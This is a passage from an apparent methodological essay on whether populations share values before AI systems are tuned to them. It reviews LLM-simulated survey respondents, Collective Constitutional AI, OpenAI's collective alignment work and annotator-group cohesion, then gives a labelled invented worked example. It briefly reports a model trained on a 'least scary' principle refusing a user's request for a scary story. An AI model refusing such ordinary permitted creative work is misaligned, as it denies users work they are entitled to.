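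| Ethical values | 0.50 | −0.22 | 0.34 | −0.10 |

On religion and corruption, the models mostly reproduced people's answer key but agreed on it too strongly, which Pothugunta and Lalor call consensus inflation. They call the result on science and economics the heterogeneity gap, because the models agreed with one another on a key that mostly differed from people's. They call the result on happiness in single-culture countries a consensus gap, because the models did not match people's key and agreed with one another less than people did.

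The researchers don't assign ethical values to any of these patterns, although its figures look like a consensus gap in both groups of countries. The reason may be another analysis, in which they pooled people and models and gave each a competence score. They list happiness, but not ethical values, among the domains where people scored higher than the models. In some domains, models scored above the average person. The researchers point out that this means only that a model's answers were close to the majority's, not that it knew the culture better.

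The label "happiness and well-being" is misleading, because the questions the researchers print for this domain are about how often the respondent's family has gone without food, medicine, cash income or shelter, or felt unsafe from crime at home. People who give the same answers may have similar incomes. A respondent also knows whether her own family went hungry, whereas a model's answer is a guess about an unspecified person. The domain produced the only clear difference between the two groups of countries, so that difference is not evidence about shared values.

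### Whether there was a human answer key to match

Pothugunta and Lalor treat each country's answer key as the truth that the models should match. They note that a low eigenvalue ratio indicates a lack of consensus, but don't report the ratio for any of the 120 combinations of country and domain. A weighted average produces a key for any set of answers, even when people don't agree, as with hot and cold remedies in Guatemala. In some domains, the models may have failed to match a key that did not describe a shared view.

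They could not have seen this from their competence scores. To compare groups of different sizes, they divide each person's score on the first factor by the score at the group's 99th percentile, so someone in every group scores about 1, however little its members agree. If everyone in a group had a competence of only 0.36, they would all score 1.

They also drop the minus signs from the scores, although negative scores revealed the lack of a common key in Guatemala and the split in the US Senate. Suppose that 60 people rate an action at 9 on a ten-point scale and 40 rate it at 2, and that the two camps' answers are just as opposed on every other question. Without the minus signs, all 100 people look equally competent. Their average rating is 6.2, so the key's answer is 6, which nobody chose. A model that answered 6 would be counted as correct.

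The length of the scale also affects the matches. The corruption questions have four possible answers, so keys of 2.6 and 3.4 both round to 3 and count as a match. The science questions have ten, and keys of 7.4 and 7.6 round to 7 and 8 and do not match, although they are much closer. This may explain some of the contrast between consensus inflation on corruption and the heterogeneity gap on science. Pothugunta and Lalor acknowledge that their rounding is a rough substitute for a formal model of ordered answers, but they do not acknowledge that it could favour some domains.

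### Sixty rows are not sixty informants

Consensus analysis requires independent informants, but six rows from one model resemble one another because the same program produced them. The models were not independent of one another either, since five of the ten are Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

When a domain has few items, such repetition can create apparent consensus by itself. The published examples contain five questions each on corruption, science and happiness. Correlations use each answer's difference from that person's average, so the fifth difference follows from the other four, and the agreement matrix can contain at most four patterns. The largest pattern therefore explains at least 25% of the matrix, even if everyone answers at random.

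A rough calculation, not from the paper, suggests that if 1,500 people answered at random, the largest pattern would explain about 26% of the variation. For 60 independent informants it would explain about 32%, because chance patterns are stronger in small samples. If ten models answered at random but each repeated its answers under all six instructions, it would explain about 42%. Ten models with nothing in common could therefore appear to exceed a population's consensus by about 0.16, close to the reported difference of 0.15 for science in single-culture countries.

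The real models didn't answer at random, and their answers varied somewhat with the instructions, so this doesn't show that their agreement was an illusion. But a positive difference is weak evidence of inflated consensus until someone compares it with what chance and repetition would produce. The largest difference in the table, 0.23 for corruption, is harder to explain by chance and repetition than the others.

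Pothugunta and Lalor repeated the analysis separately for each instruction and each model, and found that the domain still mattered most. The results for one model under six instructions measure its consistency, much as Boster's retest measured an informant's, rather than agreement between informants. Pothugunta and Lalor also found that the smallest models often fitted worst, especially on happiness and ethical values. Weak models may therefore explain some of the disagreement about ethics.

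The people and the models also answered different questions. The survey asked people for their own views, while most of the instructions asked models what somebody else would say. Elster and colleagues found in three countries that people's ratings of their own values can differ considerably from their ratings of most others' values. Japanese respondents might also agree more closely when asked how someone from Japan would answer than when asked for their own views. Asking a human sample the models' question would show how much of the inflation comes from the wording.

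The models are old by the standards of the field. GPT-4o and the Llama models date from 2024, and the most recent, GPT-OSS, is from 2025, so the exact figures probably don't apply to the leading models of late 2026.

### Answers that depend on the format

A researcher needs to know that a model's answers are stable before asking whether it shares a group's answers. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five models 180 of the questions that Durmus and colleagues collected. They reversed the order of the options, or had the models reply with a number instead of the answer's text. These changes often moved a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which is 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

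In another test, GPT-4o compared the value of lives in different countries. Without a neutral option, its answers ranked some countries above others. When Khan and colleagues added "no preference", GPT-4o chose it in every comparison. They also tried to make models answer like people from particular countries. Even with the better of two methods, the distance between models' and people's answers was on average almost twice the distance between the answers of people from different countries.

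Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, traced one such failure to unexplained answer scales. Two small models simulated respondents to the European Social Survey, which covers 30 countries. On whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish, one model ranked the countries roughly in reverse order (a correlation of −0.82 with the real averages). This was one of several questions whose numbers run in the opposite direction to what one might expect, and the instructions had not explained what the numbers meant. Labelling the two ends of the scale in words largely removed these reversals.

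For a consensus test, a misread scale is worse than random error. If every simulated informant reads the scale backwards, they will still agree with one another, and the researcher will recover a clear but reversed answer key. Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers who give surveys to models register their methods in advance and try to disprove their own results. They do not conclude that such tests are worthless.

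### Simulated people who are too much alike

Some researchers give a model a description of a person and ask it to answer as that person would, then repeat this for hundreds of descriptions. If this worked, they could run a consensus analysis on a simulated group. But the consensus test depends on differences between people, and these simulations tend to lose those differences.

Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, gave models short profiles of real World Values Survey respondents in 12 countries and compared the spread of the models' answers with that of the respondents' answers. The standard deviation was 65% of the human figure for GPT-5.4-mini, 60% for Claude Opus 4 and 87% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted individual answers less accurately than a rule that always gives the most common answer to each question.

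Much of the loss of spread came from the training that turns a raw model into a helpful assistant. Before this training, the answers from a version of Llama had 122% of the human spread. The first stage cut that to 59% and hardly improved accuracy. Further training on survey answers produced the most accurate model, but its answers had only half of the human spread overall and 11% for Nigeria.

Some narrowing is expected, because the best single guess about a person is usually the most common answer among similar people. In Ziaei's data, predicting that everyone in a country would give that country's most common answer would have been right 63% of the time, more often than any of the models, but the predictions would not have varied within a country. A researcher who chooses the model that best predicts individuals may therefore choose one that hides their disagreements. *Improving Cross-Cultural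 Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) also found that simulated answers were much more concentrated than human ones, and partly corrected this with real survey data.

Adding random variation to the simulated answers would restore their spread, but not the pattern of who gives which answer. When Wang added only the name of the country to a profile of gender, age and birth year, the typical correlation between simulated and real country averages rose from −0.03 to 0.52. Adding more detail to the profiles did not consistently improve the correlation. Within a country, simulated and real individuals' answers correlated at no more than about 0.03, while an ordinary regression on five demographic facts reached 0.21. Wang reran the simulation and found that 95% of the variation between simulated people in the same country was random.

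Such a sample consists of one assumption about the country plus independent errors, which is almost exactly what the single-answer-key model describes. It would tend to pass a consensus test whether or not the real population shared anything. Wang's models had only 7 and 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may make better use of a profile. But *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites research by Moon and colleagues in which neither profiles nor further training reproduced the correlations between answers in the World Values Survey.

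A test in Baltimore was closer to how a researcher might use simulated informants. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1 to simulate 1,271 residents, each based on a real person's profile and answers to 258 questions. They registered the predictions for 22 new questions before the next survey began, so the model could not have seen the results.

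The simulation ranked the questions by average answer fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71. It was much worse at predicting which questions would divide people: the correlation for variance was 0.31, compared with 0.92 between two random halves of the real sample. Further training on an earlier year's survey raised the correlation for variance to 0.44. Simulated residents also disagreed less overall, with an average variance of 0.06, against 0.10 among real residents.

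### When models discuss a question

Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, tested whether simulated people disagree realistically when they can talk to one another. The study used recorded discussions of a logic puzzle in which people decide which of four cards to turn over to check a rule. It replaced each participant with a copy of a language model that started from that person's original answer.

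In the 45 groups where every person spoke, 51% of the human groups ended in full agreement, compared with 85% for the model in its ordinary mode and 96% in its reasoning mode, in which it works through a problem before answering. Across all 100 groups, the human figure was 24%, but this exaggerates the contrast with the model because people who never spoke often kept an old answer on record.

Agreement was also a poor sign of accuracy. When Shao replaced the letters and numbers on the cards with words such as "maple" and "lantern", the model in reasoning mode still reached full agreement in 99% of groups, but 74% of all groups agreed on a wrong answer.

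In reasoning mode, 91% of groups agreed on the original puzzle even when the copies could not see one another's messages. They agreed mostly because they were copies of the same model. The same dependence makes Pothugunta and Lalor's 60 rows hard to interpret.

The experiment used a puzzle with a correct answer. Its main results come from one model, DeepSeek's V4 Flash, though a smaller Qwen model also agreed too often. In a supplementary test on a subjective task, the simulated groups agreed too little. The experiment therefore doesn't show that groups of models would overstate agreement about values, but it gives no reason to trust the amount of agreement they reach.

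### Whether models can replace informants

On this evidence, language models can't replace informants in a test of whether a group shares a value. The test depends on who disagrees with whom, and models are worse at reproducing that than at estimating a population's average answer. Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on AI and polling reaches a similar conclusion about opinion surveys. In it, Courtney Kennedy, Pew's head of methods, explains that AI estimates "understate the level of disagreement in public opinion" and that Pew interviews only real people.

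The best counterexample is research by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, which Ziaei describes. They based each simulated person on a two-hour interview with a real one, and the simulations predicted the participants' survey answers 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. But a researcher who has interviewed every informant for two hours could also have given them the questionnaire.

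Models may still help her to write it. The Baltimore results suggest that a simulation can identify questions that nearly everyone will answer at the same end of the scale, and those questions add little to a consensus analysis. She should not use a simulation to decide which questions are controversial enough to keep, because the simulated residents predicted controversy poorly.

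## Public input and annotator groups: how developers have measured agreement

Language models can't replace informants, so a developer who wants to tune an AI system to a population's values has to ask people. In 2023 Anthropic and a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked Americans to write rules for a chatbot and vote on them, then trained a model on the most widely accepted ones. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe the experiment in *Collective Constitutional AI*.

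### Voting on rules for a chatbot

The 1,002 participants were roughly representative of American adults in age, gender, income and region, but the researchers could not balance the sample by race. They admitted only people who had recently discussed generative AI with friends or family and read news about it, because pilots without this filter had produced more junk responses. The sample is therefore more representative of Americans who were already following AI than of Americans in general.

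Participants used Polis, an open-source platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements that other participants have written. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start with. Participants could add their own after casting at least 30 votes, and they contributed 1,127. The researchers kept 275 statements after removing duplicates, nonsense, insults and rules that this kind of training could not put into effect, such as one about reporting illegal activity.

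Polis places participants on a two-dimensional map, with people who vote alike close together, and divides the map into groups. Here it produced two, with published sizes of 708 and 386, which add up to more than the number of participants. Each statement's group-aware consensus score is the estimated probability that a random member of one group agrees with it, multiplied by the same probability for the other group. If everyone in the larger group agrees but only 40% of the smaller one does, the score is 0.40, although 79% of all voters agree.

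The median score was 0.70. The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, because Anthropic's existing rules contained 95 and they wanted a document of similar length. The resulting cut-off was 0.723, so a statement that 90% of one group and 80% of the other accepted would score 0.72 and narrowly miss it. If Anthropic's rules had contained more ideas, more statements would have counted as the public's values. After merging similar statements, the researchers had 75 principles.

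Some of the rejected statements, such as "AI should be an ordained minister", had little support overall. Others divided the two groups, including the statements that AI should put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and that it should put personal responsibility and individual liberty above collective welfare. The researchers had written both of these as starting statements. Most of the principles that survived name a good quality, such as honesty or respect, with no mention of what people would give up for it. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left the model to resolve conflicts between principles.

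### What the votes establish

The group-aware score shows that most members of both groups accepted each rule. Huang and colleagues concluded more broadly that public input might "transcend partisan divides". Ignoring passes, votes on the typical statement split about 88 to 12 in favor. Participants also rejected some statements, so they were not simply agreeing with everything. But the researchers did not test whether the votes came from one answer key or from two that overlapped.

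*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. The score protects the smaller group from the larger one, but it gives much less protection to a minority inside either group. If 100 people in the group of 386 reject a rule that everyone else accepts, the rule still scores 0.74 and is included. The score also depends on the number of groups. A rule that 86% of every group accepts scores 0.74 if there are two groups and 0.64 if there are three.

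A consensus analysis would show whether the same people kept rejecting the popular rules and estimate how far each participant's answers were from the common ones. The two Polis groups don't answer this question, because a clustering procedure can divide any set of people in two, even if they differ only in degree. If there were two answer keys, the researcher could compare them rule by rule.

The votes are public but poorly suited to such an analysis, because the average participant cast fewer than 40. If Polis had chosen the statements at random from the 275, two participants would have voted on only about five of the same statements, far too few to estimate how well they agreed. A Bayesian model can handle missing answers, and with around 140 votes per statement it might still recover a single answer key. It would have much more trouble detecting a small group with a different key.

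Like free listing, letting participants write the items has advantages, but people tend to repeat one another. Ten of the statements were about objectivity or bias. Someone who wants an objective chatbot would accept nearly all of them, so the analysis would count one shared opinion ten times. Huang and colleagues merged similar statements only after the vote. Participants had also read at least 30 statements before writing any, so the list is not an independent record of what came to mind. Their votes are less suspect, because reading a statement doesn't reveal how others voted on it, but an earlier statement can change how a person understands a later one.

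### How the model changed

Anthropic's training method, Constitutional AI, has a model compare pairs of responses against written principles and then trains it towards the responses that fit them better. Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. About half the concepts in the two sets of principles overlapped. The public's principles put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities.

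The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test and was more likely to answer factual questions that some people consider controversial. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why the landing was real, while the other model's answer was that it had no view.

One of the public's principles was to choose the response that is "least scary". When the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the model trained on that principle declined, while the other model wrote one. Participants had voted on general statements without seeing examples of how a model would apply them. Many who didn't want a chatbot to be frightening might still have been happy for it to write a ghost story on request.

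These comparisons show that changing the principles changes the model. They are not evidence that Americans share the principles, and they only partly show that the model follows them. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how well it does. *C3AI* (2025), a later study of how to write and evaluate such principles, noted that nobody had yet investigated how far a model trained this way follows a specific principle.

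### Ranking responses for OpenAI

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study in which people judged specific responses instead of general rules. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, a third of them in the United States. All could read English. OpenAI chose prompts for which the best response might be a matter of opinion. Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 of these prompts and ranked four possible responses to each.

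OpenAI then had its model GPT-5 Thinking rank the same responses according to the Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave. People agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. They agreed with it most on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and least on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% measures how well people agreed with a document, as one model interpreted it, rather than how well they agreed with one another. Suppose, for simplicity, that every judgement is a choice between two responses. In one population, everybody follows the Model Spec on 80% of the choices and departs from it at random on the rest. In another, 80% of people always follow it and 20% always choose the opposite. In both populations, agreement with the Model Spec is 80% and the average agreement between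 two people is 68%. But the first population has one answer key, while the second has two opposite ones. An agreement matrix would show the difference, because each pair of people in the second population would agree either always or never.

OpenAI focused on preferences that participants shared. Where these differed from the Model Spec, a researcher or a reasoning model drafted a change. Some proposals clarified wording that already matched what people wanted, and others changed a principle. Internal reviewers also considered risks that participants had no particular reason to think about, such as large-scale political manipulation. They adopted some proposals, postponed others and set others aside, and were less inclined to change the rules with the highest authority. OpenAI did not check the final proposals with participants, and it left disagreements among participants for future research.

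The company returned to those disagreements in January 2026 with *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), which published the criteria that the same participants had written or rated for each prompt. Ratings ran from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). One prompt came from an imaginary manager who wanted to avoid hiring women without getting sued. The average ratings favoured both a clear moral objection and a neutral, non-judgmental tone. The averages don't show whether some people wanted both or two groups wanted different things.

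Hitzig and colleagues also made a shorter version with up to four highly rated, non-conflicting criteria per prompt. For the manager's prompt, it leaves out both the moral objection and the neutral tone. They warn that the shorter version often reflects the dominant views among participants. Because they selected criteria that do not conflict, its coherence is not evidence that the participants agreed.

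In a follow-up with 982 people, 685 of whom had taken part before, the researchers tested whether the criteria could predict which of two new responses people would prefer. The predictions matched an individual's choice a little over 60% of the time and the crowd's average ranking about 75% of the time. As with the hot and cold remedies in Guatemala, an average can be stable and fairly predictable even if it describes individuals poorly.

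These data are even harder to use for a consensus analysis than the Polis votes. The published set has 986 prompts, with about 17 participants for each. Two people who each reviewed 20 randomly chosen prompts would share fewer than one on average, so most of the agreement matrix would be empty. And when a participant wrote a criterion, nobody else rated it.

Who takes part and what they see also affect how much disagreement can appear. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program update* reports that some earlier projects found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and that optimists were more supportive of how models behave. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) found that the preferences of 15,000 people in five countries varied substantially more than those of 21 language models. If people can choose only among similar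 model-generated responses, they may have no way to show that they disagree. OpenAI reduced this problem by generating responses to represent different opinions.

### Agreement inside demographic groups

Developers also pay people to judge whether a chatbot's responses are safe or offensive, and use their judgements to train and test models. Usually only three to five people rate each item, and the developer keeps only the majority's answer. If women or older people tend to rate items differently from other raters, the majority's answers don't show that difference.

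Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, collected data that show such differences. They had 123 Americans each rate the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. They dropped 19 raters for poor work, leaving 104. One sign of poor work was giving every conversation the same label, although a person who sincerely thought that none of them was unsafe would have done that too. Unlike the Polis votes, the resulting data include an answer from every person on every item.

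In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) used these ratings to measure whether demographic groups agree among themselves. In-group cohesion is the average agreement between members of a group, corrected for chance, so 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Cross-group cohesion is the same measure for pairs of one member and one outsider, and a low value means that the group diverges from everyone else. The Group Association Index is in-group cohesion divided by cross-group cohesion, so an index above 1 means that members agree with one another more than with outsiders.

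A single answer key shared by everyone can produce an index above 1, so such an index does not by itself show that a group has its own view. Under one key, the expected agreement between two people is the product of their competences, so the index equals the group's competence divided by the outsiders' competence. It exceeds 1 whenever the group is closer to the shared answers than outsiders are.

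The published figures allow a rough check of which explanation fits. Agreement between men and women was 0.175, which is probably typical of the whole pool. If everyone shared one answer key, a group's in-group cohesion should be about the square of its cross-group cohesion, divided by 0.175. The last column shows this estimate, which is not in the paper.

| Group | Raters | In-group cohesion | Cross-group cohesion | Index | In-group cohesion expected from one key |
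|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 | 0.17 |
| Latina women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 | 0.23 |
| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.13 | 0.20 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 | 0.10 |

Latina and Black women agreed among themselves almost exactly as much as a single answer key would predict, so their high indexes don't suggest a separate view. White men agreed somewhat more than predicted, which could mean they had partly different standards. Prabhakaran and colleagues attribute their cohesion to a strong tendency to call conversations safe, by nearly three to one. Asian women agreed less than predicted, perhaps because people with quite different views share that label. But the groups of White men and Asian women had only nine people each, and the chance-corrected measure differs slightly from the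 one in the formal model. A full consensus analysis of the 104 raters would be a much better test, and the complete table contains the data for it.

All the cohesion figures are well below the 0.3 that Romney and colleagues look for. But if all 104 raters shared one answer key and agreed no better than men and women did here, the eigenvalue ratio over 350 items would still be about 9.

The index can also be high for a group whose members barely agree with each other. Prabhakaran and colleagues analysed a second dataset, in which about 4,300 people from 21 countries rated how offensive social media posts were. People over 50 in China and culturally related countries had one of the highest indexes, 2.2. Their in-group cohesion was only 0.137, but their agreement with everyone else was even lower, at 0.061.

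In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) found similarly modest agreement about images. They recruited 637 people from 30 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity to rate how harmful 1,000 AI-generated images were. Agreement across all raters was 0.24, which partly reflects the study's design, because the researchers had favoured images that divided earlier raters. The index was highest, at about 1.4, for the youngest Black raters.

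Rastogi and colleagues asked people how harmful they found each image and how harmful others would find it, which separates personal judgements from beliefs about other people's. A random Black rater gave a higher score than a random white rater 57% of the time for harm to themselves, but 53% of the time for harm to others. The difference between women and men also shrank, from 55% to 52%. A developer who asked only what others would find harmful would therefore have underestimated how much the groups' own reactions differed.

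Combining items can hide a disagreement completely. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos, 2026) illustrates this with two comments that divide raters in opposite directions. If men consider only the first comment toxic and women only the second, pooling the ratings makes each gender appear evenly split, and gender seems to explain nothing. An agreement matrix avoids this mistake because it compares people's answers one comment at a time.

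Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos measured polarisation separately for each comment and found that gender and race consistently explained some of it in four datasets. In the two datasets with only five or six raters per comment, some comments remained polarised however they grouped the raters. They suspect that the relevant group was missing from such small samples, and estimate that 20 raters per comment are usually enough.

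Demographic labels may also be the wrong way to divide people. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement between raters, cautions that a person's group does not reliably predict their ratings. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) makes a related argument about slurs that some members of the targeted group have reclaimed. Comparing insiders with outsiders treats all insiders as if they felt the same way about the word. With a consensus model that allows several answer keys, a researcher can group people by their answers first and then check whether those groups are related to race, age or gender.

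## How to check that a population shares a value before tuning a system to it

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI tested whether the people they consulted shared one answer key. A developer could run such a test before training or instructing a system to follow a population's values. The closest precedent comes from foreign aid, where planning documents often contain unchecked claims about local culture. Schuster, Brewis and colleagues interviewed 392 Palestinians to find out whether a US-funded justice programme was based on correct assumptions about local views of women's rights and domestic violence (*Measuring community norms around women's empowerment in the West Bank*, 2019).

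This example of how a test would work for an AI system uses an invented country and invented answers, but the statistics are roughly what such answers would produce. Suppose a company believes that the country's residents want an AI assistant to put family obligation before personal choice.

### Stating the claim so that it can fail

The company first has to decide which people and what subject the claim covers. Here the population is all adults living in the country, including immigrants and people who have never used an assistant. The domain is advice to users whose plans conflict with what their relatives expect of them. The claim concerns a personal value, meaning what residents themselves want the assistant to do. This may differ from how they live, since someone who puts family first may not want an assistant to tell her to.

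The wording of the questions has to match the claim being tested. The West Bank questionnaire included "Women deserve equal custody of children after divorce", which is an opinion, and "Men do not want women in leadership roles", which is a statement about other people. An answer key that covers both mixes personal values with perceived norms, so it can't be read as a list of either.

Before collecting any answers, the company also writes down what would refute the claim. It will drop the claim if residents do not share one answer key, or if the key favours personal choice when both sides have a lot to lose. It will also drop it if more than a fifth of residents consistently take the other side in those cases, or if people elsewhere give the same answers. The limit of a fifth is a judgement, and someone else might choose a tenth, but setting it in advance stops the company from choosing a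 limit to fit its results.

### Choosing the people and the dilemmas

The company draws a random sample of 600 adults from the whole country, which gives a margin of error of about four percentage points. Schuster and colleagues instead recruited people in streets and shops, with quotas for gender, age, region and type of settlement. They considered this reasonable because cultural values are by definition widely shared. That reasoning assumes the values were shared, which was the question being studied. People who spend little time in public may think differently from those who do.

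Each of the 24 items describes a user's situation and two pieces of advice, one favouring the family and the other the user's own choice. Respondents pick the advice they think the assistant should give. Because they must choose one, nobody can endorse both values, and a habit of saying "yes" has no effect. The advice favouring the family comes first in half of the items.

The stakes vary to show when people think the user should put her family first. In nine dilemmas, the family needs a lot and the user gives up little, such as a holiday when her mother is in hospital. In another nine, the family needs little and the user gives up a lot, such as her home to pay for a cousin's wedding. The remaining six are hard because both sides have much to lose. In one, the user has a job offer abroad, but taking it would leave her sick father alone.

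Writing such items takes time. Schuster and colleagues started with 121 statements, split those that made two claims, tested the list in 44 pilot interviews and ended up with 60 items.

Respondents answer alone, since a daughter might not recommend the job abroad with her father listening. The company asks a second random sample of 600 residents to guess instead how many residents out of 100 would choose the family's side. It also gives the original dilemmas to 600 adults in a comparison country not considered especially devoted to family.

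| Invented results | Residents who chose the family's side | Residents' average guess | Comparison country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family needs a lot, user gives up little (9 dilemmas) | 85% | 84% | 85% |
| Family needs little, user gives up a lot (9) | 15% | 20% | 15% |
| Both have much to lose (6) | 60% | 80% | 40% |

The company should look at these percentages before calculating anything else. Residents side with the family in the hard dilemmas by three to two, which is a majority but hardly a consensus. Many researchers would stop there and record "family" as the country's answer. According to *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (2025), several tests of AI systems' knowledge of different cultures, including NormAd and CDEval, treat the majority's answer as correct and disagreement as noise.

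### A dataset that passes and a claim that fails

Two residents chosen at random give the same advice in 69% of the dilemmas, so their average agreement, corrected for chance, is 0.38. The largest eigenvalue of the agreement matrix is 243 and the second is 77, a ratio of about 3.15. Nobody has a negative score on the first factor, and the average score is 0.61. These results meet all the usual conditions for a single answer key. The weighted vote puts "family" in the key for all six hard dilemmas, each with a probability that a computer would print as 1.

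Yet the claim is false by the company's own standard, which set a limit of 20% for consistent dissent. Of the 600 residents, 390 take the family's side in the hard dilemmas and 210, or 35%, take the user's. Each person follows their own group's answer key 85% of the time. The ratio is still above 3 because the two keys are identical for the other 18 dilemmas, which are easy.

The company doesn't know about the two groups yet, but it can discover them by comparing its results with shuffled data. For each dilemma, a computer randomly reassigns the 600 answers among the respondents. The percentages stay the same, but each person's answers to different dilemmas are no longer related.

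Shuffling raises the eigenvalue ratio to about 8.5 because the second eigenvalue falls from 77 to about 28 while the largest hardly changes. The largest eigenvalue comes mostly from the lopsided percentages. When 85% of people choose the same advice in most dilemmas, nearly any two of them will agree often. If all residents had followed one answer key about equally closely, shuffling would have made almost no difference. The fall in the second eigenvalue shows that the same people were disagreeing with the majority together across dilemmas.

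Băbeanu (2018), in *A random matrix perspective of cultural structure*, tested real opinions for structure beyond chance, using the answers of 100 Europeans to 144 survey questions. The largest eigenvalue of a table of similarities is high even for random answers, so the evidence of structure comes from the other eigenvalues. Several of these were larger than chance could explain.

Băbeanu also found that such eigenvalues do not prove that groups exist. He simulated one population with two groups and another with no groups but overlapping questions, and the second eigenvalue was the same in both. If all six hard dilemmas involved a sick parent, the company might have measured one disagreement six times instead of finding two cultures. That would be a problem if the company wanted to announce that the country has two cultures, but it makes little difference to this claim, since a third of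 residents would still reject the family's side on the point that matters.

Another check is to compare the agreement between pairs of people with the agreement that a single answer key predicts. The 210 dissenters have an average score of about 0.51, so two of them should have a corrected agreement of 0.26, but their actual agreement is 0.49. *What makes partnerships work?* had accepted an overall consensus at a ratio of 2.96, then found signs of subgroups when it ran a version of this check.

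The company then fits models with one, two and three answer keys. In the example, two keys describe the answers far better than one, even after a penalty for the extra complexity, and a third adds nothing. *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI Through The Lens of Cultural Consensus* (2024) studied attitudes to AI with a model that allows several keys.

### Repeating the analysis

A ratio of 3.15 also depends somewhat on who was surveyed and much more on which dilemmas they were given. If the company repeatedly draws 600 people at random from its respondents, allowing repeats, the ratio will usually fall between 2.9 and 3.4. A random half of the list of dilemmas gives a ratio of about 6 if it includes only one hard dilemma and about 1.8 if it includes five. The six hard dilemmas alone also give a ratio of about 6, but a third of the respondents then have negative scores, much as in the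 US Senate.

Real studies have drawn conclusions from smaller differences. In *Social Values and Determinants of Cultural Fit in Quebec*, Crafa, Liu and Brodeur (2019) asked people in Montreal how well 24 words such as "assertive" described them. The ratio was 2.81 for all 147 healthy Canadians with Canadian parents, 3.12 for the French speakers among them and 3.04 for the English speakers. Crafa and colleagues concluded that the two language groups were different cultures, but ratios this close are weak evidence of that in groups of 70 and 77 people. The documentation of *Romney*, a free program for consensus analysis, describes the usual cut-offs as "diagnostics, not magical thresholds".

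Anyone who tests enough subgroups will find some with ratios above 3. Crafa and colleagues are therefore mistaken when they write that, because the method is descriptive, researchers can apply it to a group many times without risking false positives. In the West Bank, the whole sample had a ratio of 2.4 and 36 negative scores. Schuster and colleagues then divided it by gender, region, type of settlement and experience of discrimination, and reported nine subgroups with ratios above 3, six of them below 3.3. Women in refugee camps had a ratio of 3.62 but an average competence of only 0.28. No subgroup of men passed. The company could guard against chance findings by looking for subgroups in half of its data and testing them in the other half.

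Comparing the residents with people in another country tests whether the values the residents share are distinctive to them. People in the comparison country gave the same advice as the residents in 18 of the 24 dilemmas, so those answers don't distinguish the residents. For example, nearly everybody in either country would give up a holiday for a mother in hospital. The countries differ only in the other six dilemmas, which are hard ones that also divide the residents.

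In the invented case, the same two answer keys fit both countries, in different proportions. About 65% of the residents follow the key that favours the family, compared with 36% in the comparison country. The company could truthfully say that putting family first is more common among the residents than in the comparison country, but not that the residents share the value. *Political cultures* (2019) describes real countries as mixtures of subcultures that occur all over the world, and reports, using World Values Survey data, that the degree of consensus varies substantially between countries.

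Suppose the claim had been true, and 85% of residents had taken the family's side in the hard dilemmas too, with no group of regular dissenters. The ratio would have been about 17, shuffling would not have changed the second eigenvalue, and the comparison country's figure would still have been 40%.

### What a developer could do with each result

| Result | Reasonable choice | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
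| One shared key that favours family even when the user has much to lose | A default that users can change | People who disagree have to notice the default and change it |
| Several keys | A setting, or a question to the user when a hard case comes up | More questions, and some users who don't want to answer them |
| A perceived norm that few people endorse | Tell users what others may expect, but don't adopt it as a value | Some users may still face disapproval for following the advice |
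| No pattern | Make no claim about the population and follow the individual user | Less help for users who have not made up their minds |

The invented country has several answer keys. The assistant needs no tuning for the 18 easier dilemmas, in which people in both countries mostly want the same advice. In a hard dilemma, it could ask the user how much weight she gives her family's wishes, or describe both options without recommending either.

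Guessing a user's values from their age, instead of asking, can often give the wrong answer. Suppose that 75% of residents over 50 follow the key that favours family, and 55% of younger ones do. The company's best guess is then "family" for everybody, which is wrong for 45% of the younger users. Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg (2023) found something similar in surveys from 81 countries. When they grouped people directly by their values, the differences remaining inside each group were about a tenth as large as when they grouped people by traits such as gender, income or ethnicity.

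Residents also overestimated how many others would take the family's side, guessing 80% when the figure was 60%. In a more extreme case, only 30% might want the family to come first while most believed nearly everyone did. An assistant tuned to that belief would reinforce it. Telling users the real figure might weaken it, as happened with the husbands in Riyadh.

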